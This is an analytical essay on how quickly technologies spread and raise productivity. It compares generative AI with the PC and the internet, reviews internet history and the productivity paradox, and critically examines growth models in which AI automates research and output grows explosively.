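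Such mistakes appear in published articles. *The pace of technology adoption is speeding up* (Harvard Business Review, 2013) claimed that mobile phones took five years or less to reach half of households and gave 1990 as the date, which is hard to reconcile with 10% adoption in 1994. Gizmodo's *No, Tech Adoption Is Not Speeding Up* criticized a Vox article that originally confused the invention of the internet with that of the web.

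### Generative AI compared with the computer and the internet

Generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request, reached a mass audience with OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming began surveying its use in August 2024 and found that nearly 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 had used it, according to the Harvard Gazette (2024). They put adoption at 20% for both the internet after two years and the personal computer after three, the earliest point they could measure.

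They count from the first mass-market product, using the IBM PC of 1981 for computers and the opening of the internet to commercial traffic in 1995. This rule is sensible, but the result depends on it. If they counted from 1983, as Fink and colleagues do, the internet would have taken about 14 years to reach 20% instead of two. One could also date generative AI from 2020, when OpenAI opened its GPT-3 language model to outside developers, and the 40% would then be the figure after four years.

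Generative AI also had the advantages of a low price and existing networks. The first IBM PC cost more than $1,500, even without a monitor, whereas ChatGPT was free to anyone with a web browser. In The Harvard Crimson (2024), Deming was more cautious than the headline comparison, saying that generative AI's early adoption was "on the same scale" as that of PCs and the internet.

Use of generative AI has continued to grow. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026) reports that 62% of Americans were using it at work or at home in May 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. Gallup and Bick's team found use at work still rising towards 50%, while another survey found a decrease.

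ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to AI Frontier, which cites OpenAI. That is roughly one for every nine people in the world, although a weekly user may have asked only one question that week. AI Frontier also reports that ChatGPT reached a million users in five days, while Netflix took 1,277. Much of that gap reflects price and delivery, because Netflix began by mailing rented DVDs to paying customers.

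### Counting firms

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses about AI every two weeks. Until November 2025, it asked whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services" during the previous two weeks. The Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, reports that the share answering yes rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025. The Bureau then began asking about AI "in any business function", which includes marketing and bookkeeping, and the share was 17.3% that November. Because the new question is broader, joining the two series would make AI use appear to have grown by nearly three-quarters in two months.

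*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) shows that the reported share of manufacturers using AI more than doubled when the survey question changed. Growth since then has been slower. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share of firms using AI at 19.8% for the period ending on 3 May 2026, and at 37% among firms with at least 250 employees.

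Other surveys from late 2025 gave much higher figures because they counted different things. Allen compares the Census Bureau's estimate that 18% of firms used AI with survey estimates that 41% of workers used generative AI at work and 78% worked for a firm that had adopted some form of AI. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of the workers. If these firms adopt AI first, most workers can have an employer that uses it even though most firms don't. To measure growth, researchers have to use the same measure over time.

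### Trying a tool and reorganising work

All these surveys count even light use as adoption. In November 2025, 41% of American workers used generative AI in their jobs, but only 12% had used it daily in the previous week. In a survey of business executives that Allen cites, 35% used AI for up to an hour a week and another 29% used it for one to five hours.

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, call workers' adoption of generative AI "widespread but shallow". They showed workers the ten most important tasks for their occupation and asked which they performed and which they regularly used generative AI for. Four out of five occupations had adoption rates above 20%, but only one in six had a rate above 70%. No task had an adoption rate above 70%, so people doing nearly the same work differ a great deal in whether they use AI.

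Firms' use is similarly limited. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), based on Census Bureau data from November 2025 to January 2026, finds that 57% of the firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Two-thirds used it only to help people with tasks they already did, and just 2% of firms reported that AI had reduced employment. Workers used AI in 23% of firms, but only 18% of firms reported using it in a business function, so some workers were evidently using it without a formal decision by their employer.

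An employee can start using a chatbot in an afternoon, but redesigning a company's work around it may take years. The fast early adoption of generative AI is evidence about how quickly people try a cheap tool that runs on devices they already own. It is much weaker evidence about how quickly firms will reorganise, which matters more for productivity.

People may well use generative AI for more tasks as they gain experience. Bick and colleagues found that people who had used it for longer applied it to more tasks, and that workers whose jobs included tasks well suited to it were also more likely to use it for their other tasks. One explanation is that learning to use the tool takes some effort at first, but each further use takes little. But enthusiasts may simply have started earlier and tried more things, and the first finding alone isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

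## The internet within one lifetime

Someone born in 1955 was a teenager when researchers sent the first message over the network that grew into the internet. By 2026, when that person turned 71, about three-quarters of the world's people were online. If a new technology can transform both daily life and economic growth within one lifetime, the internet is among the most likely to have done so.

### From four computers to 6.3 billion people

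*A Brief History of the Internet* (1997), by Leiner, Cerf and others who helped build the network, dates the first message between two host computers to October 1969. The message travelled over ARPANET, an experimental network funded by the US Defense Department's research agency, partly so that researchers could share expensive computers. ARPANET used packet switching, which splits data into small blocks that can share a line with other traffic, whereas a telephone call tied up a whole circuit. By the end of 1969, the network connected four computers. Email followed in 1972 and remained the network's largest use for more than a decade.

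Engineers designed ARPANET's original protocol, the rules its computers used to exchange data, for a single network that never lost data. In 1973, Robert Kahn and Vinton Cerf began working on a replacement, later known as TCP/IP, that would let separately built networks connect without changing their internal workings. Every computer on ARPANET had to switch to it on 1 January 1983. The designers at first left room for only 256 networks because they expected so few, but by 1995 there were more than 50,000.

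Tim Berners-Lee, a scientist at the European particle-physics laboratory CERN, proposed the World Wide Web in March 1989 as a system of linked documents that people could read over a network. According to CERN's *A short history of the Web*, he announced the software to the public in August 1991, and CERN made it free for anyone to use in April 1993. The same year, the University of Illinois released Mosaic, an easy-to-use browser that ran on ordinary personal computers. The number of web servers rose from about 500 in late 1993 to 10,000 a year later.

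Businesses still faced a legal obstacle because the US National Science Foundation, which ran the main long-distance network, allowed only research and education traffic on it. Leiner and colleagues explain that the foundation wanted this ban to push companies to build their own long-distance networks. It stopped funding its network in April 1995, after companies had built theirs. When the internet opened to business therefore depended on policy as well as technology.

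Some early phones could go online, but mobile internet use took off only after Apple released the iPhone in 2007. *ICT Facts & Figures* (2015), from the United Nations' International Telecommunication Union, shows that mobile-broadband subscriptions per person rose twelvefold between 2007 and 2015. By then, developing countries had 39 mobile-broadband subscriptions for every 100 people but only seven fixed ones, so a phone was probably the first way many people there got online. DataReportal's *Digital Around the World* (2026) finds that 96% of the world's internet users now go online by phone at least some of the time.

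The table below shows how the number of internet users grew. The figures for 1995 to 2005 come from an ITU series that the US Census Bureau reprinted in *Key Global Telecom Indicators for the World Telecommunication Service Sector* (2009). The later figures come from ITU (2010), its 2015 report and ITU (2026). The last two columns are calculated from these figures and cover the period since the previous row.

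| Year | Users | Share of world population | New users per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 40 million | 0.7% | – | – |
| 2000 | 399 million | 6.5% | 72 million | 1.5 years |
| 2005 | 1.0 billion | 15% | 120 million | 3.7 years |
| 2010 | 2.0 billion | 29% | 200 million | 5 years |
| 2015 | 3.2 billion | 43% | 240 million | 7 years |
| 2026 | 6.3 billion | 76% | 280 million | 11 years |

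The number of people joining the internet each year rose while the percentage growth rate fell, as one would expect on an S-curve. The yearly increase may also have passed its peak, since only about 200 million people joined between 2025 and 2026. The early figures are rough. In a 1995 speech, ITU estimated that there were around 27 million users after a doubling in 1994, and thought the number likely to double again in 1995, which would have given 54 million rather than 40 million. The definition of a user is also generous, as it includes anyone who has been online in the last three months, according to Our World in Data.

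Mass use of the internet began in the mid-1990s, about 25 years after the first ARPANET message, and even then fewer than 1% of the world's people were online. ABC Color's *La tasa de personas conectadas a internet en el mundo* (2026) reports that the share passed 25% in 2009 and 50% in 2019, half a century after the first message. Fink and colleagues found a much shorter adoption lag of six years because they count from 1983 and stop when the internet arrives in a country.

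### What changed and what didn't

The internet changed communication most. In Reed College's *Case of the Day*, a teacher recalls studying a generation earlier, when students wrote papers on typewriters, carried decks of punched cards to a computer that had its own building, and paid high per-minute rates for long-distance calls. A video call to another continent now costs almost nothing extra. Looking up a fact used to require the right book or a trip to a library, and now takes seconds.

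The media changed almost as much, because anyone can now publish to a worldwide audience without owning a press or a transmitter. Advertisers followed the audience online. American newspapers' advertising revenue fell from about $49 billion in 2005 to less than $10 billion in 2020, according to the Pew Research Center.

Shopping and office work changed more slowly. Online sales rose from less than 1% of US retail sales in 2000 to only about 16% in 2024. Many office workers could have worked from home by the early 2000s, but few employers allowed it until the COVID-19 pandemic forced them to. The economists Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis estimate that Americans worked from home on about 7% of paid working days in 2019 and 28% in 2023. The equipment had been ready for years, so habits and management must have caused much of the delay.

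Physical industries changed far less. Airliners fly no faster than they did in the 1960s. Mills still make most of the world's steel in a type of furnace that came into use in the 1950s, and farmers still rely on fertilizer from a process that chemists developed before the First World War. Construction has arguably become less productive. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson found that output per worker in US construction was about 40% lower in 2020 than in 1970. The internet helps firms in all these industries order parts and coordinate deliveries, but they still need furnaces, aircraft and bricklayers.

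### The productivity surge of 1995–2004

Economists were already puzzled by computers before the web existed. In *We'd Better Watch Out* (1987), a review of a book about American manufacturing, Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The puzzle deepened over the next decade. The New York Review of Books reported that one in two American workers was likely to use a computer, up from one in four in mid-1987. According to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, in Issues in Science and Technology, computers rose from almost nothing in 1975 to more than 27% of US business investment in equipment in 1996, yet productivity growth stayed flat.

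Among the explanations Triplett (1998) considered in *The Solow Productivity Paradox* was that computers were still a small part of the economy and of the capital stock (the buildings and equipment that firms own). This is compatible with the 27% figure because computers go out of date within a few years, so a firm can spend heavily on them every year and still own much more in buildings and other machines. The 27% is also adjusted for falling computer prices, which makes the rise since 1975 look steeper than the rise in actual spending. Triplett also considered whether people had mistaken a growing number of new products for a rising percentage growth rate.

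US productivity growth then rose. *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (Syverson, 2017) gives these average growth rates for US output per hour.

| Period | Annual growth | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–1994 | 1.5% | 47 years |
| 1995–2004 | 2.8% | 25 years |
| 2005–2015 | 1.3% | 54 years |

Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, economists at the US Federal Reserve, attributed about two-thirds of the speedup in the late 1990s to information technology. Chip and computer makers became much more efficient, and firms in other industries gave their workers more and better computers. But the McKinsey Global Institute found in 2001 that six industries, including retail and wholesale trade, accounted for nearly all of the speedup. In retail, much of it came from Walmart's large stores and efficient warehouses and from competitors who copied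 them. Computerised stock tracking helped Walmart, but so did the way it organised its stores and deliveries.

The internet itself probably played a modest part in the surge, since so little shopping had moved online by 2000. Europe's experience also suggests that access to the technology wasn't enough to speed up productivity growth. Europeans could buy the same computers and use the same web as Americans, but Bart van Ark, Mary O'Mahony and Marcel Timmer found that growth in output per hour in 15 western European countries fell from 2.4% a year in 1973–1995 to 1.5% in 1995–2006.

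The American surge ended around 2004, before the financial crisis of 2008. John Fernald of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco found that the slowdown was concentrated in industries that produced information technology or used it heavily. One would expect this if firms had made a large one-time improvement, such as computerizing their stock control. *The Second Machine Age*, a 2014 book, compares digital technology with the industrial revolution. In a review of the book, the sociologist Paul Starr objected that recent advances had not yet brought sustained productivity gains.

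### Electric motors and delayed gains

The economic historian Paul David argued in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that Solow's puzzle had a precedent in electrification. The first American power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. Their share reached about half only around 1920.

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power from the shafts to each machine. An owner who only replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor gained little. The larger gains came from giving every machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and switch off idle ones, and without heavy shafts they could use cheaper, single-storey buildings. Few owners would tear down a working factory to do this, and much of the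 change came only when they built new ones. Manufacturing productivity grew rapidly in the 1920s, and David calculated that the growth in electric motor capacity could account for about half of the acceleration.

In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson worked out how much such delays distort the statistics. Suppose a firm has 100 workers and produces 100 units of output. It assigns ten of them to redesign its work around new software, so output falls to 90 while hours stay the same. After the redesign, the ten return to their usual jobs and the firm produces 115 units. Recorded productivity falls by 10% and then rises by 28%, although the redesign raised output per worker by only 15%.

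Firms don't report how much they spend on such changes, so Brynjolfsson and his co-authors inferred it from share prices. Investors value a firm's computers and software at more than their purchase price, and the researchers attributed the difference to training, new procedures and other unrecorded investments. After correcting for these, they estimated that US total factor productivity was 11.3% higher than the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% higher at the end of 2017.

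The gap widened by about 4% in 13 years, so the correction adds only about 0.3 percentage points to annual growth after 2004, compared with a fall of 1.5 points in the growth of output per hour. The correction also raises growth before 2004, when most of the gap opened, so it explains very little of the slowdown. The estimate is also uncertain, because investors may value a firm with many computers highly for other reasons, such as good management or a near-monopoly.

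A second surge could still come. Syverson found in an earlier study that productivity growth also came in waves in the electrical era. Growth accelerated from about 1915 to 1924, slowed until 1932 and then accelerated again. But that lull lasted about eight years, and the one after 2004 had already lasted longer by 2015. Unless the theory sets a date by which the gains should appear, anyone can use it to explain weak growth after any invention as the low part of a J-curve. David's example doesn't supply such a date for computers.

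### What free services are worth

When readers gave up printed encyclopaedias for Wikipedia, they spent less and got more, but only the lower spending appears in output statistics. To measure the value of free services, Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers offered Americans a choice between keeping an online service and giving it up for a year for a sum of money. By varying the sum, they estimated how much it would take for half of users to give the service up. In 2017 the amount was $17,530 for search engines, $8,414 for email and $322 for social media.

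Most of these choices were hypothetical, but the researchers also ran a version with real money, in which some participants had to give up Facebook for a month to get paid. The median value of a month of Facebook was about $48 in 2016 and $38 in 2017. These results support the view that people value free services, but they don't confirm the much larger figure for search engines.

Syverson calculated how much these services would have to be worth to explain the slowdown. If output per hour had kept growing as fast as it did in 1995–2004, the United States would have produced at least $2.7 trillion more in 2015, or about $8,400 per person. He compared this with published estimates of what internet services were worth to users beyond what they paid. Even the largest estimate was only about a third of the missing output. He also found that productivity growth had slowed in dozens of countries,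 and that the size of the slowdown was unrelated to how much each country used or produced information technology. If unrecorded digital benefits were the cause, productivity growth should have slowed more in countries that used the technology more.

The later experiments are weaker evidence against the first part of this reply than they seem. If search engines are worth $17,530 a year to each of roughly 250 million American adults, their total value is about $4.4 trillion a year. But that is the value of having a search engine rather than none, and Americans already had good ones by 2004, so only the increase in value since then could offset the later slowdown. The statistics also missed much of the benefit of running water, so correcting them for search engines alone would make recent progress look faster than it was.

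### Two lives

Robert Gordon and the economist Tyler Cowen argue that Americans saw more change in daily life before the mid-twentieth century than after it. In *The Great Stagnation* (2011), Cowen writes that, apart from the internet, material life has changed little since the early 1950s. One way to test their claim is to compare an American who lived from 1880 to 1950 with one born in 1955 who is still alive. The figures in the table are rounded, and those for 1880 are historians' estimates.

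| | 1880 | 1950 | 1955 | Recent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | 40 years | 68 years | 70 years | 79 years |
| Infant deaths per 1,000 births | 200 | 29 | 26 | 6 |
| Share of workers in farming | 50% | 12% | 10% | under 2% |
| Homes with electricity | none | 94% | 98% | nearly all |
| Speed of fast passenger travel | 50 mph | 300 mph | 350 mph | 550 mph |

The earlier life saw more change on most of these measures. A child born in 1880 probably grew up with oil lamps, horses and an outdoor toilet, and had a one-in-five chance of dying in infancy. By 1950 this person could drive a car, keep food in a refrigerator, listen to the radio and take penicillin. The American born in 1955 started with nearly all of that. Jet travel, the contraceptive pill and much better treatment for heart disease came later, but the largest changes in this person's everyday life were in information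 and communication.

Gordon also imagines giving people a choice between keeping everything invented up to 2002, including running water and indoor toilets, and having all the newer inventions as well but giving up running water and indoor toilets. He expects nearly everyone to keep the plumbing. They probably would, but this compares one of the most valuable inventions in history with about ten years of new gadgets, rather than comparing everything that changed in the two lifetimes.

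Measured by output, however, the second life saw somewhat more change. US output per person roughly tripled between 1880 and 1950 and rose by somewhat more than that in the seventy years after 1955. These figures may well understate the change in the first life, because they give little weight to the fall in infant deaths or to the end of carrying water by hand. The comparison also depends on the dates chosen. Our World in Data's example of people who saw both the first aeroplane and the moon landing fits neither life, since the first ended in 1950, before the moon landing, and the second began 52 years after the Wright brothers' flight.

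Gordon and Cowen are also writing about the United States. A South Korean born in 1955 grew up in a poor, mostly rural country, where output per person has since risen more than twentyfold. This person has lived through both the changes that Americans saw before 1950 and the arrival of the internet. Many people in the poorest countries have still seen neither. The ITU estimates that 93% of people in high-income countries use the internet, compared with 32% in low-income countries.

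For Americans, then, the earlier life probably saw more change in the home, health and travel, while the later one saw more in communication. The internet reached most of humanity within about three decades of opening to commercial use, but US output per hour grew more slowly in the decade after the surge than in the two decades before it.

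## Growth models in which AI takes over research

The main theoretical case for a new acceleration is that AI could do research itself, whereas the internet helped human researchers find and share information faster. This would speed up technological change only if AI systems can substitute for human researchers and the amount of research AI does grows fast enough to more than offset the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

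### The idea-production equation

Growth economists often describe research with the equation

g = δ·S^λ·A^(−β).

Here g is the percentage growth rate of technology, S is research effort, and A is the level of technology, measured in practice as total factor productivity. The constant δ only sets the scale.

The exponent λ describes how much the growth rate of technology rises when more people do research at the same time. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5, for instance because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how much harder research becomes as technology advances. If β were zero, a fixed number of researchers could keep technology growing at the same percentage rate forever. Bloom and colleagues' data on US productivity imply a β of 3.1 if λ is 1, and of 2.4 if λ is 0.75. With a β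 of 3.1, each doubling of technology cuts the growth rate that a given number of researchers can produce by a factor of 8.6.

Steady growth therefore requires ever more researchers. The growth rate stays constant only if λ times the growth rate of research effort equals β times the growth rate of technology. Research effort has grown by about 4% a year, so with λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, technology grows by 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25% a year. Each doubling of technology takes 56 years and a ninefold rise in research effort. If the number of researchers stopped growing now, technology would reach only about 1.8 times its current level in a century, instead of 3.5 times, and its annual growth would by then have fallen to 0.3%. Davidson considers this kind of stagnation highly plausible, because slower population growth is likely to mean slower growth in the number of researchers.

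Davidson argues that AI could restore the feedback loop that broke when richer families began having fewer children. As the economy grew, it could buy more chips and run more AI systems, which would produce more ideas and so more output. Since growth accelerated while the old loop worked, he thinks we should expect it to accelerate again.

### What ten times the pace would take

The equation also shows how much research effort it would take to fit a century of technological progress into a decade. If λ is 1, a tenfold increase in effort makes progress ten times as fast. But researchers then also use up the easier ideas ten times as fast, so to sustain that pace, effort must grow as much over the decade as it otherwise would have over a century. At 4% a year, that is about 50-fold. Including the initial tenfold increase, effort must end up about 500 times as large as it began.

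A lower λ means a larger initial jump in effort, because effort has to rise by a factor of 10^(1/λ) to make progress ten times as fast.

| λ | Opening jump | Further growth over the decade | Total rise in research effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10-fold | 50-fold | 500-fold |
| 0.75 | 22-fold | 50-fold | 1,100-fold |
| 0.5 | 100-fold | 50-fold | 5,000-fold |

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse use a λ of 0.75 but get a total increase in research effort of only about 620-fold. They replace a century of 4% growth with a decade of 40% growth, which comes to 29-fold rather than 50-fold because it compounds less often. They also say that research effort would have to roughly double every year if it grew smoothly, without an opening jump. Solving the equation shows that doubling every year would bring only about 80 years' worth of progress in the decade. A full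 century's worth requires growth of about 120% a year, or roughly 2,700-fold in total. These corrections don't undermine their argument, because they expect AI research to grow far faster than that.

### Where the twentyfold estimate comes from

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI cognitive labour is growing about 25-fold a year. They get this figure by multiplying two trends. The computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the amount needed to run a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, so the same hardware can run ten times as many copies.

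The tenfold figure comes partly from prices. In late 2022, OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) for GPT-3.5. Less than three years later, a model that scored better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, cost about $0.04 per million. MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that developers get about ten times as much out of training each year, because they use 4.5 times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient. They assume that a gain in training can make models cheaper to run by about the same factor.

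One of their own footnotes undermines this last step. According to the footnote, developers usually need four times as much effective training to halve the cost of running a model of the same ability. By that rule, a tenfold gain in training would make models only about 3.2 times cheaper to run, and AI labour would grow about eightfold a year. The fall in prices supports the higher figure, but only for models that perform at the level of GPT-3.5, which could not do a researcher's job.

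The claim that AI labour is growing 600 times faster than human research effort comes from dividing their annual growth rates, 2,400% (a 25-fold increase) and 4%. Measured by doubling time, the ratio is about 80, because AI labour doubles about every eleven weeks and human research effort about every 18 years.

Either way, AI would quickly go from doing a negligible share of research to doing most of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine AI starting as the equivalent of 100,000 expert researchers, compared with about ten million human ones. If it grew 25-fold a year, the AI workforce would catch up in about 17 months. Their "century in a decade" would begin around the time AI matches total human research effort, or possibly a few years later. They think AI will probably match human effort within two decades, and could do so well within one.

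They acknowledge that they may also have underestimated growth. Developers can use extra computing power to run smarter models instead of more copies of the same model, and one outstanding researcher can achieve more than many average ones. Their 25-fold figure also leaves out better ways of using a model after its initial training, which the AI company Anthropic informally estimated to provide another threefold gain each year.

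### A century in a decade without a feedback loop

The claim doesn't require recursive self-improvement. In the conservative scenario, power shortages prevent larger training runs just as AI matches human research effort, and AI systems that improve AI software do not set off a self-sustaining acceleration. Each year, computing power for running models doubles and efficiency improves 2.5-fold, so AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in ten years.

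MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that this would bring more than 300 years' worth of technological progress in the decade. Solving the equation in continuous time gives about 280 years' worth. Progress rises much less than effort because of β. At their 4% rate, human research effort takes about 59 years to grow tenfold, so multiplying the final amount of AI effort by ten adds a little less than 59 years' worth of progress.

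The table shows what the same equation gives when one of the assumptions fails. Every row uses a λ of 0.75 and a β of 2.4, except that the last row replaces the power λ with a logarithm.

| Assumption | Years' worth of progress in the decade |
|---|---|
| Conservative scenario | 280 |
| Computing power stops growing but efficiency still improves 2.5-fold a year | 125 |
| Efficiency stops improving but computing power still doubles every year | 80 |
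| AI systems do only a thousandth as much research as assumed | 110 |
| Research effort rises with the square root of AI labour | 100 |
| Research effort rises with the cube root of AI labour | 55 |
| Progress rises with the logarithm of research effort | 40 |

The argument can hold even if the estimate of how much research an AI system does is a thousand times too high, because fivefold annual growth would make up the difference in a little over four years. But it is sensitive to how quickly returns diminish. If ten times as much AI labour does only about twice as much research, as in the cube-root case, a decade would bring about half a century of progress instead of a full century.

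### Are AI systems equivalent to researchers?

MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers who would contribute as much. This makes AI equivalent to researchers by definition, but nobody has observed that number growing 25-fold a year. They use trends in computing power, training efficiency and the price of reaching a given test score. To connect these trends with research, they assume that research effort rises in proportion to the number of AI systems, and they acknowledge room for disagreement.

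Diminishing returns may be less of a problem for AI systems than for human researchers. When a country expands its research workforce, it may have to hire less able people, and an analysis by Ekerdt and Wu (2024) attributes about half of the apparent duplication effect to this. AI systems would avoid this problem because all copies of a model are equally able. But copies of one model may tend to produce the same ideas and make the same mistakes, which would make duplication worse.

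Much research also consists of waiting for experiments. If AI systems first take over the work that many of them can do at once, the remaining work will increasingly be experiments that have to happen one after another. The logarithmic case in the table comes from a suggestion by the economist Philip Trammell, which MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss in a footnote. It leaves out the rising difficulty of finding ideas. A ten-million-fold increase in effort then raises technological growth from 1.5% to 19.6% a year, slightly more than the tenfold speedup needed. Including that difficulty, the decade brings only about 40 years' worth of progress, which would still be a large acceleration but is less than half of what MacAskill and Moorhouse claim.

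They reply that AI could design better experiments, get more out of existing data and often use simulations instead. They allow for a further tenfold increase in the effort required, and still conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. But this allowance doesn't change how quickly returns diminish, which matters more than the amount of effort required.

We have little evidence about the returns to research effort at such a scale. Bloom and colleagues estimated the exponents from a period when US research effort rose 23-fold. The conservative scenario applies the same exponents to a ten-million-fold rise, and nearly all of that effort would come from AI rather than human researchers.

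### Can the growth in computing last?

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest training runs to grow about another 10,000-fold before hitting power shortages and other limits, probably within a decade. The past trend is also uncertain, as the 90% confidence interval for annual growth in training compute in 2022–2024 runs from 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold. A revised version of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* on the website of Forethought, a research group, adds that larger initial training runs seem to bring smaller gains than they used to.

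The conservative scenario needs 1,000 times as much computing power for running models, but no further growth in training runs. Reaching that level in ten years means doubling the amount of computing every year. Because chips provide about 35% more computing per dollar each year, spending would have to grow by 48% a year, or about 50-fold over the ten years. If spending started at $500 billion a year, it would reach about $25 trillion, roughly a fifth of today's world output.

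Keeping up the present 2.5-fold growth would be much harder, because spending would have to rise about 470-fold, from $500 billion to about twice today's world output. The current trend could last through the decade only if chips became cheaper much faster, or if AI had already made the whole economy grow far faster.

The argument is more promising if it relies on efficiency, since a 2.5-fold improvement every year would be enough even with a fixed stock of chips. But efficiency might not keep improving that fast without more computing power, because developers also need chips to test new methods.

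### Growth of 30% a year

Faster research doesn't necessarily make output grow faster. Davidson examined how likely "explosive growth" is before 2100, which he defines as growth of more than 30% a year in gross world product, the total output of the world economy. At that rate, the world economy would double in less than three years, compared with about 23 years at 3% growth. A decade of such growth would multiply output almost 14-fold, about as much as a century at 2.7%.

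Davidson bases his argument partly on the restored loop between output and ideas. He also found that many standard growth models predict explosive growth if machines can replace human labour, including models that economists built to explain the steady growth of the last century. He thinks 120 years of steady growth is too short a period to rule out another rise in the growth rate, given how much the rate has increased over the last 10,000 years.

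Tom Davidson considers explosive growth plausible but far from certain. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reports that he tentatively gave it a 30% chance this century if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. The experts in the best survey he could find were much more sceptical. All of them thought it 90% likely that average growth in output per person would stay below 5% a year until 2100. But the survey gave them no information about AI or earlier accelerations, and they rated their own expertise at about six out of ten.

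Erdil and Besiroglu, then at the research organisation Epoch AI, are more confident. They think that if AI that can do most or all of the tasks in the economy arrives this century, explosive growth before the century ends is about as likely as not, and they call probabilities below 20% unreasonably low. They define explosive growth as output exceeding its previous peak by at least 30%, so a recovery from a disaster doesn't count.

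Their main argument combines research with ordinary production. In the long run, the idea-production equation implies that technology is proportional to research effort raised to the power λ/β, which is about 0.32 on Bloom and colleagues' estimates. Suppose AI and robots do all the work, and the economy doubles its machines, AI workers and research effort. Output would double even with the old technology. The extra research also eventually improves technology by a factor of 2^0.32, or about 1.25, so output rises 2.5-fold in total. The economy can then pay for an even larger expansion, and growth becomes hyperbolic.

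Growth can accelerate even if some inputs, such as land, are fixed, as long as doubling the others raises output by more than about 60%, not counting improvements in technology. But accelerating growth might hit some other limit before it reached 30% a year. Using the slowdown in population growth as the one known example of such a limit, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate a 40% chance that another would appear before growth became ten times faster. They consider land, energy and capital the most likely limits, but estimate that world output could rise at least a hundredfold before land or energy ran short. They put the chance that such a limit would prevent explosive growth well below 40%, partly because doubling labour and capital today seems to raise output by much more than 60%. But the 40% figure is based on a single example, so it could be much too high or too low.

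### Robots, factories and savings

Erdil and Besiroglu also show that explosive growth could happen without any technological progress after AI becomes capable enough. An economy that invests its output in AI workers and machines can grow very fast if the workers are cheap. In their model, growth exceeds 30% a year if

cost of an AI worker < $150,000 × s^(10/7),

where s is the share of output that people save and invest. They estimate the cost at $15,000 from the price of AI chips in 2023 and a guess that a human brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 calculations per second. The economy then needs to save 20% of its output, which is normal for a rich country. If the brain performs 10^16 calculations per second instead, which is near the upper end of the estimates, the cost is $150,000 and people would have to invest everything they produced. Hardware prices halve about every two and a half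 years, so waiting eight years would roughly cancel out this tenfold difference.

The estimate leaves out robots, which AI would need for physical work. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a price of about $100,000 for an industrial robot. Adding one to each AI worker raises the cost to $115,000 and the required saving rate to about 83%. But robots can work at night and on weekends, so MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that one robot could work the hours of five people. That would reduce the cost per human worker replaced to $23,000 and the saving rate to about 27%. Whether robots become cheap and dexterous enough therefore matters about as much as the cost of computation.

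Mass production could make humanoid robots cheaper. The cost of solar panels has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total number produced. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if humanoid robots followed the same pattern, they would be about 97.5% cheaper by the time factories made a billion of them a year. But the factories would take time to build, and new car factories and power plants usually take one to three years. In one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples, automated factories could double in number in two years at full capacity, but they spend three-quarters of their capacity on building more factories. Their number therefore grows by 75% every two years, or about 32% a year, which is just above the threshold for explosive growth.

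No large economy has grown nearly that fast. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that China kept up growth of around 10% a year and briefly reached about 15%, so explosive growth would require doubling that peak rate. They think this is feasible with AI helping to build the new factories. But China was copying technologies from richer countries, and it could also sell them goods and buy their machines. The world as a whole would have no richer economy to copy or trade with.

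More AI workers would also have to produce things that people want. A larger human population buys more of the same kinds of food and houses, but if only the number of AI workers grows, each person would have to consume much more. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that people could do this without new products, because giving everyone the standard of living of the richest people in their country would raise output enormously.

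Erdil and Besiroglu's remaining argument is that AI could cause a one-time jump in output. Suppose AI can do 90% of tasks in almost unlimited amounts, and people concentrate on the remaining 10%. Those tasks then get ten times as much labour. If other tasks can replace them only to a moderate extent, the paper's formula gives a 100-fold rise in output. That is growth of 58% a year if the rise takes ten years, but only 6% a year if it takes eighty. They consider this their least robust argument. They estimate that all the world's computing hardware at the time could have run at most 100 million simulated workers, so an almost unlimited supply of AI labour would require far more chips.

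### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015, published in a journal in 2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that such an acceleration had already begun. His model combines information, meaning computers and software, with conventional inputs such as labour. The outcome depends mainly on how easily information can replace the other inputs. If it can do so easily, cheap computing takes over more and more of production, and growth keeps rising. Otherwise, the economy still needs people for the rest of the work, and cheaper computers make less and less difference.

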